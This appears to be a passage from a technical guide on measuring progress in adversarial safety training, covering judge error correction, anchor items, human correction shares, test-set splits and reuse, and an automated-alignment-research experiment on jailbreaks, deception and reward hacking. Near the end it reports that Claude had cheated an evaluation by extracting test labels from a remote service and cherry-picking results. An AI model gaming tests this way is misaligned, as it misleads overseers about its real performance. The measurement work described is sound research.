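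Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real comparison in which correcting for the judge's errors made the estimate less accurate. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology exam questions, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with a single set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval far from zero.

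This happened because the judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. It was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies every other error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but left an interval from −64 to +53 points.

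A different method did better. It makes an estimate from a human-labelled sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine it. This put Gemma 3 ahead, although by about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model with their intervals, and making a weaker claim when the rates differ between models or the judge is poor.

Error rates can change with the attacks as well. An attack that samples many responses per goal gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If the judge's specificity is 0.95 and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of twenty harmless responses. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that made up to 10,000 tries per request appeared to be the strongest before the researchers corrected for false flags and the weakest afterward. Their correction multiplies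 the success rate by the share of flags that are correct, so it doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed.

In a late round, it may be most reliable to have people check the judge's labels instead of using the formula. If a judge flags 80 of 1,000 responses, people can read all 80, then read a random sample of the other 920 to look for missed failures. The sample should be large, because even if 100 sampled responses were all safe, the 920 could still contain about 27 failures. Measuring progress with a different judge from the one used in training also helps, because the model may have learned to exploit the training judge's errors.

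### Finding out what moved with anchor items

A team that has measured its judge's errors once still has to notice when they change, because the provider may update the underlying model without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes detecting such changes by having the current judge regularly rescore anchor items that already have human labels.

Li tested this on simulated streams of ratings for assistant replies and summaries, replacing the judge partway through with a real, slightly more lenient model. With 200 anchors and one at every fifth position, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. With 50 anchors and one at every twentieth position, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When the judge became much harsher, the method reacted so slowly with the smaller set that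 it attributed the change to the target system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. These were ratings of general quality, so a safety team would have to test how many anchors it needs.

Judges are only one possible cause. To separate them all, the team changes one thing at a time:

| Suspected change | Comparison to make | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version | Old and new judge label the anchors | Responses and rubric |
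| Annotators | Current annotators relabel the anchors under the old rubric, and the team compares the original labels | Responses and rubric |
| Policy | The same annotators label the anchors under the old and new rubrics | Responses and annotators |
| Target model | Annotators label old and new models' responses to the same prompts in one mixed batch | Prompts, annotators and rubric |

Suppose a judge labelled 60 of 200 anchors unsafe in round 1, and its new version labels 72 of the same anchors unsafe in round 3. The team should check individual labels as well as the total, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In this case, 14 anchors went from safe to unsafe and 2 went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If the current annotators, using the old rubric, still give almost all the anchors their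 original labels, the shift came from the judge.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Li found that, on the first dataset, a standard statistical test repeated after every new anchor score raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Checking once per round makes false alarms much less likely, but ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, still have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

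A good anchor set includes clear refusals, clear failures and many borderline responses, where a change in standard will show first. The set shouldn't be used to correct the failure rate, because an ordinary test has fewer borderline cases. Annotators should see the anchors mixed in with new work, and nobody should use them to train the target or the judge. Annotators will eventually recognise some anchors, so the team needs replacements, and should use old and new anchors together for a round before retiring any.

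### When to relabel earlier rounds

If the labels on the anchors shift, old and new failure rates may no longer be comparable. The team has to relabel earlier rounds if the shift is large enough to change a conclusion, such as whether M2 is safer than M1. It does not need to run the old models again if it saved their responses.

After a judge update, the new version can relabel all the stored responses, usually at little cost. If the annotators' standards have drifted, relabelling a random sample from each earlier round will show how much the rates would change and whether the rest are worth relabelling.

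A policy change may affect only one category. Suppose the team counts advice from fictional characters as unsafe in round 3, but didn't in rounds 1 and 2. If M2 writes the same broker stories as M0, it will appear less safe than M0. Relabelling the fiction prompts from the first two rounds fixes the comparison. The team should also relabel any of those prompts it plans to reuse for training, or the next model will learn from two conflicting rules.

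The team should record the rubric and judge versions used for each label and keep the old labels alongside the new ones. If neither the old responses nor the old model is available, the team has to start a new series and mark the break on its chart.

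## The share of items that need human correction

When a model drafts the labels or the improved responses, the correction share is another possible measure of progress:

correction share = items that reviewers changed / items that reviewers checked

If reviewers check 500 drafts and change 90, the share is 18%. Teams like this number because it is easy to calculate, since the labelling tool usually stores both the draft and the final version. It also helps with budgeting, because a reviewer can usually approve a good draft faster than repair a bad one. But the share can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the model.

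### What counts as a correction

Suppose that a judge has labelled the broker story and a model has drafted a safer version of it. The reviewer can do several things that all count as corrections:

| What the reviewer does | Example | What it suggests if it happens often |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the label | Marks the original story unsafe after the judge passed it | The judge is unreliable or the rubric is unclear |
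| Edits the response | Removes a company's name from a good draft | The drafting model is close but misses details |
| Rewrites the response | Keeps the prompt and writes a new story | The drafting model doesn't follow the policy |
| Discards the item | Throws out a garbled or duplicate prompt | The prompts are poor, or the drafts are beyond repair |

A single share that combines edits, rewrites and label changes is hard to interpret. Edits and rewrites measure the target model's performance only if it wrote the drafts. If a stronger model wrote the drafts, they measure that model's performance instead. Label changes measure the judge's performance.

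Counting changed items also treats a corrected comma like a new story. To measure the size of an edit, researchers often use HTER, which comes from machine translation:

HTER = words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved / words in the corrected text

HTER is a better guide to the reviewer's effort than to how unsafe the draft was. If a reviewer changes "I can recommend this share" to "I cannot recommend this share", HTER is only 1/5, or 0.2, even though the edit reverses the meaning. Rewriting a safe answer in a friendlier tone could score 0.6.

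Many items can need correction even when the average edit is small. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), a project on translating mathematics into formal code, a second expert reviewed every annotation. The final versions overlapped 93.5% with the passages the first expert had marked. That figure could result from slight changes to every item or large changes to a few.

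Edit size also depends on the correction tool. If a draft names the same company five times, a reviewer who edits the finished text has to remove all five mentions. With *onPanda* (2026), a tool for correcting model responses, the reviewer fixes the first mention and the model then generates the rest of the text to be consistent with that fix. If a team switched tools between rounds, its edit counts could fall even if the model had not improved.

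### Replies to hate speech

Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, reported detailed figures on human corrections over several rounds. They were collecting counter-narratives, which are non-aggressive replies to hate speech, rather than training a chat model for safety, but the loop was similar. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 880 pairs of a hateful statement and a reply, collected with the help of 20 experts from non-governmental organisations. The model generated new pairs, and three trained reviewers approved, edited or discarded each one. After about 500 accepted pairs, the researchers retrained the model on everything collected so far and repeated the process.

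The original 880 pairs were version 1 of the dataset. These are the results for the next four versions:

| Version | Accepted untouched | Accepted after editing | Discarded | HTER of edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 35.8% | 62.7% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 34.0% | 64.1% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 5.7% | 47.1% | 47.3% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 10.9% | 50.1% | 39.0% | 0.33 |

The edited share rose by 14 points, probably because reviewers were repairing pairs that they would earlier have discarded. Counting only edits would therefore make the model seem to have got worse. If discards also count as corrections, the share falls from 98.5% to 89.1%. As a share of accepted pairs, edits fall from 96% to 82%. A team needs to choose its definition before the first round, or it will be able to pick whichever trend it likes.

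The reviewers' work got lighter. HTER fell even among the pairs they edited, so the growing number of untouched pairs cannot explain the whole decline. But the drafts also became more alike. Novelty, a measure of how far the vocabulary differs from earlier versions, fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and a measure of repeated phrases more than doubled. More than half of the pairs in version 5 were about hatred of Muslims. The reviewers said that the untouched pairs tended to be short and somewhat stereotyped, and added little to the dataset. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from the model producing safe, familiar material.

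Fanton and colleagues then tried four ways of restoring variety, all starting from version 5. One combined the other three and produced the most novel dataset. Reviewers discarded 30% of its drafts, compared with 39% in version 5, but accepted only 4% untouched, compared with 11%. Someone looking only at the untouched share would have concluded that the model had got worse, even though more of its output was usable.

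### Using corrections to decide when to stop

*Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) recommends that projects that lack the resources for a separate test set stop labelling when the share of items needing correction stops falling. The project trained a grammar parser for medieval Latin, which is very different from chat models, but it was unusually well controlled. In each of nine rounds, the latest model analysed about 200 sentences from household inventories, Pizzorno corrected the analysis, and a new model was trained on all the corrections so far. After the first round, every batch had the same mix of sentence lengths.

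Pizzorno also built a fixed test set of 200 sentences, so the signal can be checked. The table compares the share of words corrected in each round with the test error of the model that wrote that round's drafts. Both measures count words that the model linked to the wrong word or gave the wrong grammatical relation.

| Round | Test error of the drafting model | Words corrected | Minutes per sentence |
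|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% | 2.57 |
| 3 | 38% | 23% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 30% | 14% | 0.85 |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 8% | 18% | 0.50 |

The batches and the test set came from the same archive, so the two percentages should be close, as they are in round 1. By round 5, Pizzorno was correcting only half as many words as the test error implied, and by round 9, more than twice as many as it implied. Missed errors or a test set harder than the batches could explain the low figure in round 5, but neither explains round 9. Pizzorno attributes the plateau to Latin that allows more than one analysis. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the last drafting model disagreed with the test set on only 8% of words. The question can't be settled by comparing annotators, because there was only one.

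Whatever the cause, relying on this signal would have ended the project too early. The share was lowest in round 5, when the newly trained model scored 0.72 on the test. After four more rounds, the score was 0.92, though the extra corrections may not explain the whole gain, because Pizzorno also rebuilt one of the parser's inputs just before the two biggest jumps. The share was also a poor guide to the work required, since the time per sentence fell by about 40% between rounds 5 and 9 while the share rose slightly.

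A related signal comes from active label correction, in which a team sends people only the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Taneja and Goel (2024), in *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?*, had GPT-3.5 label three datasets and trained a smaller model on the results. They then used the small model to estimate the chance that each label was wrong:

estimated chance of error = 1 − p(existing label | item)

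where p is the probability that the small model gives to the label. People check the items with the highest values, the small model trains again on the improved data, and the process repeats. The yield is the share of flagged items that turn out to need correction. It fell from one iteration to the next as errors became scarcer, and Taneja and Goel propose it as a stopping signal, together with accuracy on a random test set that people have labelled.

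The method saves a lot of checking. GPT-3.5 had mislabelled 29.8% of a set of questions about air travel. Taneja and Goel's version, which also corrects or sets aside some doubtful labels automatically, needed human checks on 22.5% of the set to produce a model that scored within one percentage point of one trained on correct labels. However, they simulated the human checks using the known answers, so the simulated reviewers made no mistakes.

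A team could use this method on a judge's labels, but it shouldn't report the yield as the share of labels that need correction. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 40 of the first 50 flagged labels are wrong, the yield is 80% but the error rate across all labels is 10%.

A low yield can also be misleading if the small model has learned the judge's mistakes, which is why the random test set is necessary. If a judge passes every piece of advice given by a fictional character, a model trained on its labels will probably do the same and won't flag the errors. Taneja and Goel trained one model on labels with random errors and another on labels with the same proportion of GPT-3.5's own errors. The first was 97.2% accurate and the second 84.0%, probably because GPT-3.5's mistakes were plausible enough for the model to learn.

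*RLTHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to preference labels for training chat models. An AI model labels everything, people annotate selected items, and the process repeats. The best results came when people had annotated 6% to 7% of the items, and the gains shrank over successive iterations. Those percentages measure how much people annotated, not how many of the AI's labels needed correction.

### What model developers have published

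No developer seems to have published a correction share for each round of safety training, so there is little evidence of how it changes over time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) comes closest. It describes the correction process but doesn't give the share. Meta's annotators compared two responses and could then improve the one they preferred, by editing it or by telling the model what to change. The edited response ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. Meta ran six rounds of training but reports only that "a portion" of the preference data included an edited response.

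Even if Meta had published the share of responses that annotators edited, it could have overstated how many needed correction, because Meta encouraged annotators to improve responses they already preferred. Less information is available for the next generation, Llama 4. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and collect training data, describes the model card's account of data collection as vague.

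Some newer training loops may have few human corrections to count. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses a safety classifier to label the responses to each new set of attacks, and *ReSI* (2026) rewards the target model based on automatic safety scores. A team using either method can still estimate a correction share by having people check a random sample of the labels.

### Adjusting for harder prompts

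Meta also made its prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved, in order to target its remaining weaknesses. This is sensible for training, but it can make the correction share rise while the model gets better. Here is an invented example in which the target model drafts the responses:

| Prompts | Share of round 1 | Corrected in round 1 | Share of round 2 | Corrected in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
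| Easy | 80% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 18% | 100% | 23% |

The model improved on both kinds of prompt, yet the overall share rose from 18% to 23% because hard prompts went from a fifth of the total to three fifths. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates in a young population and an old one. Their solution is to apply one fixed mix to both:

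adjusted share = Σ wₖ × rₖ

where wₖ is the fixed weight for prompts of kind k and rₖ is the correction share for that kind. With round 1's mix, the adjusted share for round 2 is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35%, or 11%, so the share fell by 7 points. With round 2's mix, round 1 would have had a share of 34%, and the fall is 11 points. Both are valid, so the team should choose the mix before it sees the results and keep using it. It should also publish the share for each difficulty level, since readers may care more about the hard prompts than about any average.

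The adjustment works only if "hard" is defined the same way in every round. If it means "whatever the current model gets wrong", the category changes with each version and the rounds can't be compared. A team could instead sort prompts by tactic, or by how often M0 fails on them over several tries. Kinds of attack with no counterpart in round 1 need a separate line in the report.

Small groups also make the share hard to estimate. If round 1 had only 100 prompts, 20 of them would be hard, and if 10 of those 20 needed correction, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

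Hard prompts may become harder as attackers learn. To check this, the team can have M0 and M1 both draft responses to a sample of round 2's prompts, then give reviewers the drafts in one mixed batch.

### When the share falls but the model hasn't improved

The opposite mistake, reading a falling share as progress when the model hasn't improved, is harder to notice because everyone hopes to see the share fall. Reviewers' errors distort the correction share just as a judge's errors distort a failure rate. Let d be the share of bad drafts that reviewers catch, and f the share of good drafts that they change unnecessarily. Suppose that 20% of drafts need correction in both rounds and f is zero. If d drops from 90% in round 1 to 60% in round 2, the observed share falls from 18% to 12%, even though the model is no better and more of its mistakes are now in the training data.

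Reviewers may catch fewer errors because they have come to trust the model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers gave some of their 410 annotators suggested labels from a language model for subjective tasks. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved the labels they chose towards the model's. The model then scored much higher when evaluated against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. Many decisions about a safety policy are also matters of judgement, so safety reviews will probably show some of the same effect.

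People do not always defer to the AI, though. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) inserted errors into some of the material and found that annotators were sensitive to possible mistakes by the AI. Annotators who saw the AI's markings also agreed with each other much more than those who did not. That may mean they did better work, but people who start from the same suggestion can also agree because they all accepted it. Agreement between assisted reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are still checking carefully.

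Relaxing the policy also lowers the share. If the rule against financial advice used to require a warning about risk and no longer does, reviewers will approve drafts that they would have edited a month earlier. If the team records a reason for each correction, it can see whether the fall is confined to missing warnings. Anchor items will also show a change in the labelling standard.

Attackers can also run out of new ideas. If they keep sending variations on the broker story, M3 will have seen dozens of good responses to it and will draft another without trouble. A fall in novelty, like the one in the counter-narrative project, is a sign of this. The team should calculate the share separately for prompt families that are new in this round. If there are few of those, a low overall share is very little evidence of progress.

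### Checking the reviewers

The most direct check is to plant errors. The team takes some good drafts, adds mistakes of the kind the model makes, and mixes them into the normal work. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, d is about 0.6. Assuming f is close to zero, an observed share of 12% then implies that about 20% of drafts needed correction. With only 100 planted errors, the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 24%. The planted items should cover easy and hard prompts, because a reviewer who spots a named company at once may miss a recommendation spread over six turns. The team must exclude the planted items from the correction share and remove them before training.

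A random audit checks accepted items for real errors instead. Suppose reviewers corrected 120 of 1,000 drafts and accepted the other 880. Someone else examines 200 of those 880 and finds 18 (9%) that should have been corrected. About 79 of the 880 accepted drafts therefore probably needed correction, which again brings the total share to about 20%. The audit has to sample from everything that reviewers accepted, including short and apparently obvious items, since tired reviewers accept those without checking them carefully.

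The drafts can influence the auditors too, so at least some of the second reviews should be blind. For labels, the second reviewer should see the prompt and the response but not the suggested label or the first reviewer's decision. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators made their own judgement before they saw the model's. This order keeps the human judgement independent while still letting annotators use the model's help. In several cases, the model was right about examples that people had overlooked.

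*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows reviewers two conflicting model outputs, so that there is no single suggestion to approve. But if reviewers see only the items on which the models disagree, they won't see the errors that the models share.

A blind reviewer can compare the draft of an edited response with the corrected version, shown in random order. OpenAI used a similar method to compare models in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), where reviewers rated the safety of anonymised responses from 0 to 3. Applying this method to corrections gives an estimate of f. If blind reviewers think 30 of 100 edited drafts already met the policy, many edits were about style, and the correction share overstates how often the model failed.

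If the team also uses the corrected labels to score models, it should check whether the labels favour the model that suggested them. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, tools running GPT and Claude models proposed some of the annotations, which experts then refined. On those items, the GPT and Claude models under test scored 70% as high as on the rest of the data. The same was true of the other models, so there was no sign of bias.

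These checks can give conflicting results. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but the audit suggests they catch only 60% of real ones, the planted errors were probably too obvious.

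## Setting aside test sets before training

Both the reviewers and the prompts affect the correction share, so a team also needs a fixed set of prompts to test every version of the model on. Keeping those prompts out of training takes discipline, because the prompts that best expose the model's weaknesses are also the ones the team most wants to train on.

### Splitting a round's prompts

Attackers reuse their own work, so the team should start by removing near-duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find once software has stripped out capitals and punctuation. For close variants, it can break each prompt into overlapping three-word sequences and calculate

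similarity = sequences found in both prompts / sequences found in either prompt

Suppose an attacker copies a 60-word prompt and changes only the company's name and the sum of money, one word each. Each changed word alters three of the prompt's 58 three-word sequences, so the two prompts share 52 of their 64 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.81. Paraphrases share far fewer sequences. To find them, the team has to compare the prompts' meanings, for example by measuring distances between their embedding vectors, and have a person check the borderline pairs. The team should also compare new prompts with the test sets from earlier rounds. Duplicates stay in the attempt log because they still count as attempts.

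The next step is to group the remaining prompts by family. If the team skips this and sends a random fifth of all prompts to the test set, a test prompt will have no relative in training only if the rest of its family also lands in the test set. The chance of that is 4% for a family of three and practically zero (0.2¹⁹) for a family of 20.

The right breadth for a family of prompts is a matter of judgement. Grouping every prompt that uses fiction into one family may force a third of the data onto the same side of the split, but if a family includes only prompts from the same template, the test set may contain tactics that also appear in the training data. A good compromise is to record both the template and the tactic, split by template, and withhold a few whole tactics as a harder test. Paraphrases, translations, corrected responses and later turns of a conversation belong on the same side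 of the split as the original prompt.

The team must make the split before training any model, including the reward model, the judge and any attacker model. A judge trained on the test responses will probably label them more accurately than it labels other responses. To keep the split consistent, software can turn each family's name and a secret key into a fixed number from 0 to 99, then send families numbered below 20 to the test set and those numbered 20 to 29 to the validation set. A new version of the broker story that appears in round 4 then goes to the same set as the old ones.

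The team then freezes the test set by saving the prompts, family names and policy version with a checksum, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. If someone later finds a faulty prompt, the team should issue a new version and retest the saved models on it, because quietly editing the old version would make earlier scores impossible to reproduce.

Finally, the team restricts access to the test set. Developers can study failures on the validation set, but for the final test they should submit a model and get back only a score. People who read the test failures will naturally write training data to fix them, so the test influences training even if nobody copies a prompt.

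Setting aside test sets means the model gets no training on some weaknesses that the team already knows about. If a withheld family exposes a serious danger, the team should train on it, remove it from the test set and ask attackers for a replacement.

### What each set can show

| Test set | What a good score supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of this round | The model learned more than the exact prompts it trained on | Most test prompts have relatives in training |
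| Test splits from all earlier rounds | The model has kept its earlier gains | The attacks are old, and the team has used the sets repeatedly |
| Whole families withheld | The training carries over to unfamiliar templates or tactics | The same attackers may have written both sides |
| Sealed set, opened rarely | The final score owes little to repeated selection | The attacks become outdated, and each use makes the set less independent |

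Withholding an entire attack method or subject area makes the test more demanding still.

A set of withheld families is less informative than its number of prompts suggests, because a model that resists one prompt in a family will probably resist the others. With n prompts in equal families of m, the effective number of independent prompts is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, 200 prompts in ten families are worth about 19 independent prompts, while 200 prompts in a hundred families are worth about 133. The team should therefore withhold many small families instead of a few large ones.

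### Testing every model on every round

Dinan and colleagues tested each of their models on each round's attacks, and their results show that such a table can easily mislead. The models were offensive-language classifiers, so an attack succeeded if the classifier labeled an offensive message safe. The starting version, A0, had trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Each message workers wrote had to fool A0 in round 1, both A0 and the retrained A1 in round 2, and both A0 and A2 in round 3.

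Each round produced 1,000 offensive messages, of which the researchers used 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They added nine harmless chat messages for every offensive one. They trained each new model on the Wikipedia comments and the training messages from every round so far. As a control, workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to fool. The researchers split these the same way and trained S1, S2 and S3 on the training messages from one, two and three batches.

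The scores are F1 for the offensive class. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test set | A0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
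| Attacks, round 1 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Attacks, round 3 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Attacks, all rounds | 0.0 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The zeros come from how the researchers collected the data. A message entered round 2 only if A1 had passed it as safe, so A1 was bound to miss every offensive message in that round's test set. The same is true of A2 in round 3 and of A0 in all three rounds. The change from 0 to 64.4 therefore does not measure how much training on round 2 improved the model on such attacks. If workers had collected the messages by attacking some other classifier, A1 would probably have caught some of them.

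This effect was strong in round 3, where A1 scored 32.1 and beat A2 by 32 points despite having less training, because the messages in that round had to fool A2 but not A1. A1 might score even higher on unselected attacks. The two models shared much of their training data, so a message that fooled A2 was more likely than most to fool A1.

The bottom row has the same problem. The totals for A1 and A2 include a round of guaranteed zeros, so the rise from 40.6 to 55.5 to 67.6 exaggerates the improvement. A3 and S3 make a better comparison, because nobody selected any of these messages to fool either of them. A3 scored 67.6 and S3 only 41.8, although both trained on the same number of extra messages.

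A3 had the advantage of training on other messages from the same three rounds. Dinan and colleagues don't describe grouping messages by worker or tactic, so one person's variations on an idea could have ended up in both the training and test sets. This may explain part of the 26-point gap. S3 had the same kind of advantage on ordinary messages, but beat A3 there by only about four points.

There is little sign that later training undid the earlier gains. A3 scored 0.8 and 2.3 points below A2 on the first two rounds, but each test set had 100 offensive messages, so differences that small could easily be due to chance.

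The drop on Wikipedia comments, from 83.3 to 78.0, is more informative. Between A0 and A3, recall on offensive comments rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%, which means A3 wrongly flagged about two and a half times as many harmless comments. This is a classifier's equivalent of over-refusal and a good reason to keep a test set unrelated to the attacks.

Dinan and colleagues also published figures for all the messages that workers submitted, including those that failed. These figures avoid the selection problem, and from round 2 onwards two classifiers judged every message:

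| Share of submitted messages passed as safe | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Conversation round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By A0 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 94.5% |
| By the newest model | – | 31.7% | 19.1% | 78.2% |

A0 passed at least as many messages in rounds 2 and 3 as in round 1, so weaker attackers do not explain why the newest models passed so few. This is good evidence of progress against single-message attacks.

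The last column covers a different task, in which workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with something offensive. A3 was given only the replies, without the conversation, and passed 78% of them. The test splits from the first three rounds could not have revealed this weakness because they contained only single messages. The researchers then collected 3,000 replies that had fooled the classifiers and used 2,400 of them to train new ones. The best new classifier with access to the conversation scored 66.4, while the same design without the conversation scored 59.0.

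### Twenty rounds and an independent test

Dinan and colleagues collected the attacks in their test sets through the same process as those in their training data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used a more independent test and continued for 20 rounds. Its task was natural language inference, or deciding whether a sentence follows from a given paragraph. This task is unrelated to safety, but the method of collecting data was similar.

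Workers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs under one of three conditions. Some had no model to fool, some tried to fool a model that never changed, and some tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Including the unchanging model separates the benefit of having a model to fool from the benefit of retraining it. All three conditions ran at the same time of day, and nobody worked in more than one. Each condition produced 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 to 7,700 passed a check by other workers.

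Three of the paper's authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 examples for the test set without a model to fool. The team had 15 workers label each example and removed 21 examples because too few workers gave the intended answer.

After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. After 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated opponent was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The model trained on attacks against the unchanging opponent scored in between. People scored 93.2%. A team that had stopped after round 4 would have concluded that adversarial data was worse for training.

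Attacks took workers longer to write and check than ordinary examples, so each cost about twice as much. Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value. The data also helped a newer model that was not used to collect it. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary data and to 85.8% with the attacks on the updated opponent. This 2.7-point gap is smaller than the gap for the original model, so some of the benefit may have been specific to the model that workers attacked.

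A test set written by independent authors can still cover the same subjects as the training data. The experts wrote about the same ten paragraphs as the workers, and the final models had seen roughly 700 training sentences about each paragraph. On two outside test sets, all three final models did about as well as the starting model, which had trained on none of the new data. Similarly, if a safety team's experts write new prompts for familiar rules, the team will learn whether the model can handle new wording, but not whether it can handle a new subject.

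Wallace and colleagues also pooled validation examples from all three conditions and found the same trend as on the expert test. A team that cannot afford expert writers could do the same. Each model has an advantage on data collected the same way as its training data, so a test set drawn equally from each collection method is fairer than one drawn from a single method.

### How reuse wears out a test set

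Even a perfectly separated test set stops being reliable if a team keeps using it to make choices. Suppose that 20 candidates for M1 all truly fail 5% of the time. On 500 prompts, each should fail about 25 times, but chance commonly moves the count by about five in either direction. The luckiest candidate will typically fail only about 16 times, or 3.2%. If the team picks that candidate and reports its score, it will claim a reduction of more than a third, even though the model would still fail 5% of the time on new prompts.

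The best observed failure rate will on average be about

p − c × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true failure rate, n is the number of prompts, and c depends on the number of candidates. It is about 1.2 for 5 candidates, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. With 5,000 prompts instead of 500, the best of the 20 would appear to fail 4.4% of the time, so a larger set reduces the problem without removing it. The formula assumes that the candidates' results are independent. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the bias smaller.

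The usual solution is to choose a candidate using the validation set and run only that candidate on the test set. This protects a single round, but over many rounds the test set can become a validation set. If M3 fails the test and the developer changes the training until it passes, the final score is the best of several tries. Developers should therefore log every use of the test set, including unreported runs.

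A team can check for wear by writing a new test set in the same way as the old one, without selecting prompts for their success against any version, and running M0 and M3 on both. These results are invented:

| | Failure rate on the old set | Failure rate on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 40% | 42% |
| M3 | 6% | 14% |

M0's results suggest that the new set is about two points harder. M3's failure rate rises by eight points, so roughly six of them probably reflect training choices that suited the old set. The team should use both sets for one round, then make the old one a validation set. To avoid the same problem with the sealed set, it should open that set only for major decisions, such as a release, and replace it after a few uses.

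### Automated researchers with separate tuning and test benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes an August 2026 experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included complying with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), deception, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion at the expense of the truth). For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The winning method was typically the best of about 150.

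With so many attempts, the highest score was bound to be partly luck, so the researchers gave their tests different roles:

- The agents tried to improve the target's score on three to five tuning benchmarks per behaviour. They knew the names of the benchmarks and the scores, but never saw the test prompts.
- One further benchmark per behaviour stayed hidden from the agents.
- Petri, an auditing tool in which another model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour, provided the final test.
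- Tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following served to reject methods that made the target much less capable.

The hidden benchmark for jailbreaks was more demanding than the one for power seeking. For jailbreaks, the agents tuned on two benchmarks and the researchers tested on a third, which used an unfamiliar type of jailbreak and a different grading method. For power seeking, the researchers tested on other games from one of the tuning benchmarks, which is closer to withholding a few prompt families than a whole benchmark.

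The hidden data was stored in a separate user account that only the evaluation program could read. This precaution was sensible because Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting test labels from a remote service and cherry-picking results.

To put different benchmarks on one scale, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 each method covered:

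share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean across the tuning benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them.

On the tuning benchmarks, the share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. Chen and colleagues report that the top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, but they show the size of those gains only in a bar chart, without exact figures. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set and left Petri as the test.

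Petri rates conversations from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, and the paper prints its scores for two of the behaviours. The final column converts them to a share of the gap, on the assumption that 1 is a perfect score:

| Behaviour | Gap closed on tuning benchmarks | Petri before | Petri after | Gap closed on Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads) | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |
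| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |

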